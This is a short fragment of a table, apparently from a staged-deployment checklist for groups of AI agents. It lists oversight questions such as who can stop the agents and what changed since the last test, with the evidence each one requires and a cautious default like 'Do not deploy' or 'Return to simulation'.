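| What happens in a larger group? | Simulations with more agents than the next stage will have | Keep the present number |
| Who bears the losses? | Savings for each firm, and repair bills for those who pay them | Do not enlarge |
| When will the operator enlarge or pull back? | Written figures and dates for each stage | Stay at the present stage |
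| Who can stop the agents? | A named manager on duty, and a recent rehearsal with the printed timetable | Do not deploy |
| Has anything changed since the last test? | Dated lists of models, prompts, tools, partners and rules | Return to simulation |
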